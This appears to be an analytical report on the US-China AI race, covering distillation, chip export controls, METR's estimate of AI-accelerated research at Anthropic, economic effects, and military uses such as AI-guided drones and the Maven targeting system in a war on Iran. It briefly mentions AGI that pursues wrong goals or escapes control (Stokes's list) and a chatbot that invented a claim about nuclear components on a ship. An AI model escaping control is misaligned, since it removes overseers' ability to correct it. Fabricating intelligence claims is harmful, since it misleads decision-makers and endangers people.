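Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation helps them. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis ranking, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but the Chinese companies may also have improved faster because following is easier than leading, or because they tuned their models to well-known tests.

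Late 2026 is a partial test of whether distillation shortens a lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, partly to these measures. The US government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

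Distillation lets a follower learn only from models it can use, so it may keep up with the best public models while falling further behind the ones companies keep private. If American companies stopped selling access to their best models, they would lose revenue but keep more of their lead.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. If most of its progress came from America, China would also slow down when America did. A country relying on its own resources would keep going and might overtake. Knowing that China is eight months behind does not settle which of these is true.

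The falling cost of AI also helps followers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls 13-fold each year, which would bring it to less than a quarter of its starting level after seven months. Training also takes less computing power than it did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it were three times too high, OpenAI would still have used more than three times as much computing power as Moonshot.

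Leaders benefit from falling costs too, and American models now compete with Chinese ones on price. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis ranking at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

### Chips and export controls

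The clearest American advantage is in computing power. The United States had five times China's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, according to Segal's figures. The difference between individual companies can be much larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 36 times as many as DeepSeek. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the Stanford index, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though this excludes Chinese state spending.

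More chips let a company run more experiments, train bigger models and serve more customers. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with five times the chips could run about five times as many copies of an AI researcher or weapons designer, so measuring the lead in months of model quality probably understates it.

American export controls try to preserve this advantage by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have partly avoided them by renting chips abroad, and the new American rules target those rentals. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were as close to the frontier as before, a 12-month interval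 would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, adding about three months to its average lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

A few extra months of lead would not allow anyone to dominate China. Export controls could matter much more if AI research came to depend mostly on how many automated researchers a country could run, because the country with more chips would then start ahead and also improve its AI faster.

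### How much AI now speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

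Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8.

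The evidence has two large gaps. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of it concerns tasks with clear answers. Much real research isn't like that. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things its competitors don't, which is weak evidence that secrecy protects a lead.

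AI now does more of the work in AI research and development. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. OpenAI's researchers now each run AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per day, up from half a day. These figures measure activity, and a company could run ten times as many agents without making ten times as much progress.

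METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That seems too confident, because the underlying estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 and covers one company for one year. But METR's findings still count against expecting the gap to stay as it is, because they show that a leader can speed up.

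Countries that are behind in AI can also use it to speed up their research. scaling01 notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was among the best at optimising the code that runs on AI chips, and such optimisation lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. If American research went at twice its old pace and Chinese research at one and a half times, the gap would grow each year by six months of progress at the old pace. If both countries doubled their pace at the same time, the gap would stay the same size, but China would cover it in half the time, so an eight-month lag would shrink to four months.

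### Whether the lead could become decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first country to build AGI might still be unable to dominate the others. They doubt that it would be the only country with AGI for long enough to gain military superiority, because the technology could be stolen and robotics is progressing slowly.

The measurements from 2026 mostly support those who doubt that a lead in AI would last long enough to be decisive. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years might be decisive, but the American lead appears to be less than a year, even when unreleased models are included. He compared the advantage to the 20 or 30 years of technology that separated the two sides in the Gulf War. For an eight-month lead to produce a gap that large, weapons research would have to go 30 to 45 times faster than it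 used to. METR found that the pace of research had only doubled, and only in AI research.

The paper's argument gets weaker, however, as AI research speeds up. According to the paper, many supporters of racing believe that a decisive advantage is close once AI can substantially accelerate AI research. This was largely speculation when the paper came out in July 2025. AI has since sped up research, at least at Anthropic, though probably not by enough to make a short lead decisive. Faster progress would also make theft less useful, because a stolen model would go out of date sooner. If research went ten times faster, a thief who could not improve the model would fall as far behind in five weeks as it otherwise would in a year.

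Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore right about the lead that exists today, but they could be wrong about a future one.

### Signs that the gap is widening

Several developments in the next year would show whether followers are still catching up:

| What to watch | Latest figure | Sign of a widening gap |
|---|---|---|
| When a Chinese model matches Claude Mythos Preview | scaling01's forecasts run from December 2026 to March 2027 | No match by the end of June 2027 |
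| Time between Moonshot's major releases | Six months | A year or more |
| Gap on the Artificial Analysis ranking | 18 points | Further growth after the next big Chinese releases |
| Pace of research at American laboratories | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Three or four times, without a similar rise in China |
| Time that American companies keep their best models private | 15 weeks for Mythos Preview | Six months or more |

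The date when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview would be the most informative sign, because it would directly show how long China took to catch up, without anyone having to guess how good unreleased models are. The match should be on private tests, since a Chinese model that did well only on public tests might have been tuned to them. The ranking is the least reliable sign, because it jumps with every major release.

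If Chinese companies lost both their overseas chips and their access to American models' outputs, and still stayed within six months of the frontier, they would have shown that they can keep up using their own resources. That would make it much harder to believe that America could stay far enough ahead for long enough to dominate China.

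## What AI has done for national economies so far

The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building data centres rather than from using AI, and it is small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimates that the buildout had raised American output by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. He thinks AI has also begun to make workers more productive, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

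That fits Ding's theory that general-purpose technologies pay off slowly. It is weaker evidence against accelerating growth, which would also look modest at first.

### Spending on data centres

Companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP, on American data centres and their equipment. They would have spent some of this anyway, so Furman counts only the 1.3 percent of GDP above the earlier trend. About three-quarters of that pays for imports, such as chips made in Taiwan, which add to other countries' output. The rest comes to about 0.3 percent of American GDP.

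Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which he warns in *What If?* tends to show small responses. Even so, the AI boom has not lifted investment in general. Outside data centres, computers and communications equipment, private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24. Factory construction fell 22 percent in the past year. AI may not be the cause, but the fall in factory construction weakens the case that the boom will help America build weapons.

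Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took. Five companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, will probably spend over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. This spending reflects what the companies expect from AI rather than what it has achieved so far.

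Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for AI to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were each more than tripling their AI revenue annually in late 2024. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. That equals about 0.3 percent of American GDP, though many of the customers are abroad. AI could be worth much more to its users than they pay for it, or less if many firms are paying for experiments that fail.

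### Gains from using AI

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, so the latest year looks ordinary. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists also think, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

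The most promising figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in a year, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector produces roughly 5 or 6 percent of American output, so the extra six percentage points would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth. Some of that gain may come from data centres renting out more computers rather than from people working better with AI. In manufacturing, productivity fell 0.1 percent over the latest year.

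Surveys of executives seem to disagree about how much AI has raised productivity. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 734 executives, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to its *AI Survey Appendix*, the executives credited AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected 3 percent in 2026. But *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that nine in ten reported no effect on productivity over three years. The results could both be right if a few firms gained a lot. For example, if one firm in ten became 18 percent more productive and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 1.8 percent.

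Official statistics may also miss early progress. When a firm spends months retraining staff and rebuilding its software around AI, statisticians count the hours but little of the value of what it has built. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea, thinks the rise has started because productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. If he is right, growth should have stayed clearly above its recent average, but over the latest year it was barely above it.

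### How fast AI is spreading

Wells (2026) points out in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that people have adopted AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. By August 2025, 55 percent of Americans said they used it. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that electricity took roughly three decades to overtake steam in factories.

The comparison favors AI because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, while factories had to buy motors and rearrange their machines to use electricity. Comparing how much work each technology does would be fairer. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Electric motors supplied a similar share of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about a decade after electrification began. On this rough measure, AI is spreading faster than electricity did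 but is still near the start. Hours of use also leave out agents that work unattended, so the measure will become less accurate as agents spread.

Estimates of business use of AI depend on what the surveys count. TechInformed reports that at the end of 2025 about 18 percent of American firms used AI, while 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The figures differ partly because the first counts a corner shop and a company with 100,000 employees as one firm each. About 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

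The share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *AI is changing work more slowly than leaders expected* (2026). AI models improved a lot in those months, so better models evidently do not lead more firms to adopt AI right away. But firms that already used AI may have been using it much more.

### Who is gaining

The United States accounts for a far larger share of the world's AI development than of its AI use. The figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

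| Measure | American share of world total |
|---|---|
| Venture funding for generative AI start-ups | about 75% |
| Capacity in clusters of AI chips, May 2025 | about 74% |
| Large AI systems, 2024 | 47% |
| Visits to ChatGPT, November 2025 | 19% |

The chip figure is less reliable than it looks because the dataset behind it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The ChatGPT figure probably overstates America's share of all AI use, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

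China comes second on most of the paper's measures. Its private investment in AI is far smaller than America's, but its government spent an estimated $56 billion on it in 2025. The European Union is third, with about $50 billion of private AI investment from 2013 to 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

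American shareholders have gained the most so far. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. But share prices reflect expected profits, which companies may never earn. Across nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the latest year, while workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI may have contributed to both changes, but neither figure isolates its effect.

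A country can dominate the AI industry without taking most of the gains from AI, because foreign customers benefit too. If a German firm pays an American company $20 for AI that saves it $100 of work, $80 of the benefit stays in Germany.

### The White House paper on a second Great Divergence

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another. It reasons that AI will raise output by making economies more efficient, and that investment, model quality and adoption are early signs of which countries will benefit. The United States leads on most of these measures, so it seems likely to gain most.

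The size of the gain is very uncertain. The paper collects estimates that include Daron Acemoglu's, one from Goldman Sachs, and one by Aldasoro and colleagues. Spread evenly over ten years, they imply very different growth rates:

| Estimate | Output gain after ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 0.7 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 1.8 to 3.8 points |

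The Council says AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025, but it is wrong to suggest that this rules out the lowest estimates. Acemoglu was estimating the gains from using AI, and a country can spend heavily on data centres without becoming more productive. Furman's much smaller figure also shows how much imports affect the calculation.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution fits poor countries better than it fits China. The paper reports that Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, was only 11 months behind the United States. It attributes Europe's slow growth largely to structural causes that predate AI. It also sets aside AGI, the kind of AI most likely to make one great power pull far ahead of another.

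The paper has an obvious political purpose. Its last section praises President Trump's policies and predicts that his deregulation alone will raise GDP by 6 to 17 percent by 2045, more than most of its estimates for AI. It also notes that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7. But the growth figures end in September 2025, and the partnership only began that December. The investment and usage data come from outside researchers and are still useful, but the argument for American dominance needs more evidence than the paper offers.

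### Tools and agents in RAND's simulations

Existing data cannot show what would happen if AI replaced workers instead of helping them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, simulates both possibilities for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In one version AI remains a tool. In the other, autonomous agents do whole jobs, including research, and a country can run more of them by buying more computing hardware. The two versions calculate output differently:

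- Tools: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65
- Agents: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

The model calculates output from physical capital, technology and the work done by people and AI agents. If there were as many agents as human workers and each did one person's work, output would rise by 57 percent with the same capital and technology. If each agent did the work of ten people, output would be almost five times as high. Agents also improve technology by doing research, with diminishing returns.

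Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values from wide ranges:

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 3.68 |

A minority of runs with explosive growth raise the averages for agents. The median growth rate was 4.6 percent, which would make the agent economy about 1.7 times as large as the tool economy by 2045. In 2 percent of runs, the tool economy grew faster.

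In most runs, the gains from agents also began to appear only after a decade or so. Growth changed little where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up over 90 percent, annual growth was more than 30 percentage points higher by 2045. Modest growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with even the most extreme runs.

The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can run and on the share of GDP a country invests in that hardware. Sytsma varied that share from 0.3 to 10 percent. America's extra spending on data centres, at 1.3 percent, is already well above the bottom of the range. Imported chips add little to GDP when a company buys them, but they could run agents in American data centres for years.

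The simulations compare two ways of using AI in one economy, with no trade and no rivals. Applying them to a contest between countries would mean assuming that one great power used agents while the other did without them for 20 years, which seems very unlikely. Even then, the average gap would be smaller than America's present lead over Russia, which has not brought dominance.

### Telling slow adoption from early acceleration

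Suppose AI now adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That contribution might rise by 0.1 points a year if firms adopt AI slowly, or double every year if growth is accelerating.

| Points added by AI | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Acceleration | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Nobody could detect the difference between the two paths in 2027, because revisions to the data could hide it. In December 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, which alone adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth over the year. By 2029 the two paths would be more than a percentage point apart, and the difference would be easy to detect.

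Other figures could show sooner whether growth is accelerating. If it is, far more than one executive in ten should soon report that AI has made their firm more productive, the share of American firms using AI should climb well above 20 percent, and AI companies' revenue should grow faster than spending on data centres. If all three measures stay roughly where they are through 2028, slow adoption will be the better explanation.

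Manufacturing productivity is the figure most relevant to military power. It has barely grown in America since 2019, so growth of 3 percent or more a year for several years would suggest that AI was changing how factories work. That growth would help America gain on China only if Chinese factories were improving more slowly.

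## How better AI becomes military strength

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to give American forces several thousand cheap autonomous drones within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and most were a model that costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. The programme fell short even though American companies led the world in AI throughout those two years. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, blames purchasing rules and a weak manufacturing base for much of the shortfall.

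### From an idea to a fielded weapon

Suppose an AI invents a drone swarm in which each drone finds and attacks air defences by itself, without a radio link that an enemy could jam. Engineers still have to turn the idea into a detailed design, then build and test prototypes. Companies have to set up factories and find suppliers. Soldiers have to learn to use the swarm, and their commanders need new doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it. The times below are invented to illustrate where AI would help most.

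| Step | Today | With much better AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 months | 1 month | Checking simulations against reality |
| Prototypes and testing | 12 months | 6 months | Flights in bad weather and under jamming |
| Factories and parts | 24 months | 16 months | Construction, machine tools, motors, batteries |
| Training and doctrine | 12 months | 7 months | Large exercises, reorganising units |
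| Total | 60 months | 30 months | |

AI makes the design work 12 times faster here, but the whole process only twice as fast.

Physical limits constrain even the design of a drone swarm. A small drone can't carry much computing power, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on the chips that fit. Models that reason about what they see take too long to decide. The AI flying the swarm would therefore be much less capable than the one that designed it.

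Testing can take longer than design. The US Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because soldiers can stop using a cheap drone that fails. It would be riskier to test a swarm that chooses its own targets this way, because it might choose the wrong ones. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects trust in military AI to replace the technology's ability as the main limit on its use (CNAS 2026).

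Factories need parts and materials that software cannot supply. Some electronic parts for motors have only two or three makers, often none of them American. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American weapons cannot use Chinese components. AI might design a motor that needs less rare earth metal, but a company would still have to build a plant to make the motor.

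AI could save more time in training. Americans who operate larger drones need at least a year of training. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says that soldiers can learn to use some AI-guided attack drones in about 30 minutes. But units would still have to keep hundreds of drones clear of their own aircraft and artillery, assign radio frequencies, and move large numbers of batteries to the front.

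Simple weapons can go through all this quickly. The small American company SpektreWorks won a contract for its LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. The company had a head start, though, because it had copied an Iranian drone.

A country that is behind in AI could catch up by setting up production faster or by building more drones each month. If a rival started work on the swarm eight months after the leader and also needed 30 months, the leader would have the only swarm for eight months. If the rival could set up production in eight months instead of 16, both would field the swarm at the same time. If the leader instead started production eight months before its rival and built 10,000 drones a month, it would have 80,000 when the rival started. A rival building 50,000 a month would draw level two months later.

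### Why armed forces are slow to adopt new weapons

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. More money covers the cost but often doesn't bring about the reorganisation. Horowitz, who later worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, tells ChinaTalk that people who expect AGI to transform war often confuse a technical breakthrough with its adoption by a government. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs first but China will adopt them faster.

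Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, saw this problem himself. In 2006 the Army tried teaming drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq, and the brigade's commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an older drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in winds that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme until 2025 anyway, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme.

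Better AI would not have fixed this by itself, because junior officers already knew that the pairing didn't work and had no good way to tell the people in charge. Lack of trust can also keep a useful system from being used. While the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in 2024, one captain put off installing AI software on a warship because nobody had established how to use it in combat.

Steckler thinks a total war against a peer would remove most of these obstacles, as it did in Ukraine, where commanders at first dismissed cheap drones. But a state that wanted to exploit a short lead in AI would have to reorganise its forces before the war, when resistance is strongest, because it might have too little time left if it waited for the fighting to begin.

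### Stokes's five mechanisms

Jacob Stokes sets out a wider account of conversion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes five ways in which it could add to American or Chinese power or reduce it:

- It could speed up economic growth and increase productive capacity.
- It could give a state more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
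- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could pursue the wrong goals on a large scale or escape control.
- It could have further political effects, including damage to social cohesion.

The last two could leave a country weaker for having built AGI first. Even the first three would require a state to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for drones at $300 each, so a far more intelligent AI pilot would be worth having only if it was cheap enough to lose with the drone.

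Stokes's analysis, which he calls "informed speculation", is more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as evidence that it will. His test of cost also counts for less when the stakes are highest, because a government that believed AGI could disarm its main rival would pay almost anything for it.

### Brilliance and speed on the battlefield

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people overestimate what brilliance or speed can achieve against a competent enemy. He expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but smaller than talk of wonder weapons suggests.

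Part of his argument comes from game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can win more than a third of the rounds on average against an opponent who chooses at random. Generals can also act unpredictably, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. But generals have to move real troops, and an AI that watched them closely enough would not need to guess.

Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if the Allies had realised sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger is right that the plan would still have been a gamble even if an AGI had found it. But the example also supports the view that better AI could bring a large military advantage, because France and Britain were Germany's peers and France fell in six weeks. An AI that found good gambles more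 often than human generals do could be a great advantage, at least in a war without nuclear weapons.

A well-prepared defence is harder to outwit. Its troops spread out and hide, support one another with different weapons, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could look for the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks the attacker would still suffer heavy losses.

He accepts that superhuman speed might change this, for example if drone swarms overwhelmed local defences before anyone could react. But the enemy would respond, as both sides in Ukraine have with jamming and nets. It would also concentrate its fire on whatever was hurting it most, so the attacker would need constant replacements. An army run by AGI would then be limited by how fast its factories could resupply it.

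Stephen Biddle attributed much of the Gulf War result to Iraqi mistakes. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued more broadly that armies learned during the First World War to survive modern firepower by using cover, dispersing, coordinating infantry closely with artillery, and holding reserves well behind the front. If these skills still reduce the advantage of better weapons, AI would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies more than the gap between two skilled ones.

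Biddle's theory depends on soldiers being able to hide, and thousands of cheap drones make that much harder. In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine. Both armies have used far more drones since then, but they have adapted in ways his theory would predict, with decoys, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that mask body heat. A sensor that could detect soldiers despite all of these measures would seriously weaken the theory.

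Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, predicts a much more sudden change, with AI beyond human ability arriving within about a decade and causing an "immediate and total disruption" of strategy and war. An army's stock of drones could not change that quickly, though strategic thinking might well do so.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The most useful military AI in Ukraine only guides drones at the end of their flight. A pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects the target, and the drone then steers itself over the last few hundred metres, or sometimes up to two kilometres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Joshi says ordinary pilots without this help hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time and elite pilots up to 75 percent, while AI-guided drones hit theirs more than 80 percent of the time.

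This greatly reduces the cost of a hit. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. A $300 guidance module that raised the hit rate to 75 percent would cut that to about $1,070. An army could destroy three times as many targets for the same money, with pilots who needed much less training.

The enemy can make the same improvement to its drones. Russian and Ukrainian drones have both used the same family of Nvidia processors, which Russia gets through grey-market suppliers. Automated guidance has not replaced pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that fully automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

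The swarms that Amodei describes are further off. The head of the company that makes the $300 modules said in January 2026 that people had overstated the progress on swarming. Horowitz suggests that armies may not want drones to communicate with one another, since an enemy could jam or hack the signals. He thinks one person might instead supervise 50 drones that each attack alone.

### Maven and the war on Iran

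When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. It marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile could attack each one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

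An official cited by Steckler says computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

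Maven could therefore process at least ten times as many targets as American forces were striking. Choosing targets was no longer the bottleneck, so something else limited the campaign, such as a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reporting that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

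The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that American aircraft essentially neutralised Iran's air defences within 100 hours. Nearly nine months later, however, the leader's son was governing Iran, and the country was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of their strikes for victory.

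Maven also did not prevent one of the worst American mistakes in decades. On the first day, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

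Officials disagree about how far AI was to blame. In March, some told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review said some staff trusted Maven too much. These staff had expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

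These explanations are compatible. People supplied the bad data, and Maven cut hours of work on the target list to minutes, leaving less time to notice the mistake. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one. Choosing targets faster lets a force strike more wrong targets in the same time. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, going from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 raises the number of mistaken strikes from one a day to ten, unless the force also gets better at checking.

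### What Iran can show about China

Defeating Iran's air defences is weak evidence that AI would help America defeat China's. Maven needs a steady supply of data, and in 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. China could jam or attack many of these sources, and Steckler reports that it is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. China's AI is also only months behind America's. Mistakes would be more dangerous in a conflict with China, too. Torpey describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after an analyst's chatbot invented a claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran.

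The lack of a political victory is more informative, because a peer should be harder to coerce than Iran. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, goes further and calls the war America's "first taste" of an era in which cheap drones and AI help weaker states compete with the United States (Scharre, 2026). The US military, the world's strongest, copied its LUCAS drone from Iran, which supports his view.

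But Maven only helped American forces use the weapons they already had. Aschenbrenner's argument is about weapons designed by a superintelligence and built in enormous numbers, and no war has tested those. The war on Iran is therefore much stronger evidence against the belief that faster targeting wins wars than against the belief that a large enough lead in AI would win them.

### Whether robots would remove the bottlenecks

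Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the weapons, which would answer much of what Weisiger and Steckler say about production. If robots could construct and run factories around the clock, they might cut the factory step in the swarm example from 16 months to four. The whole process would then take 18 months, including 13 for testing and training.

Robots would also remove America's disadvantage in labor costs. A drone factory in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn more than $5,000. That difference would hardly matter if factories in both countries needed few workers. Parts would still cost American manufacturers more until America could make its own motors and batteries.

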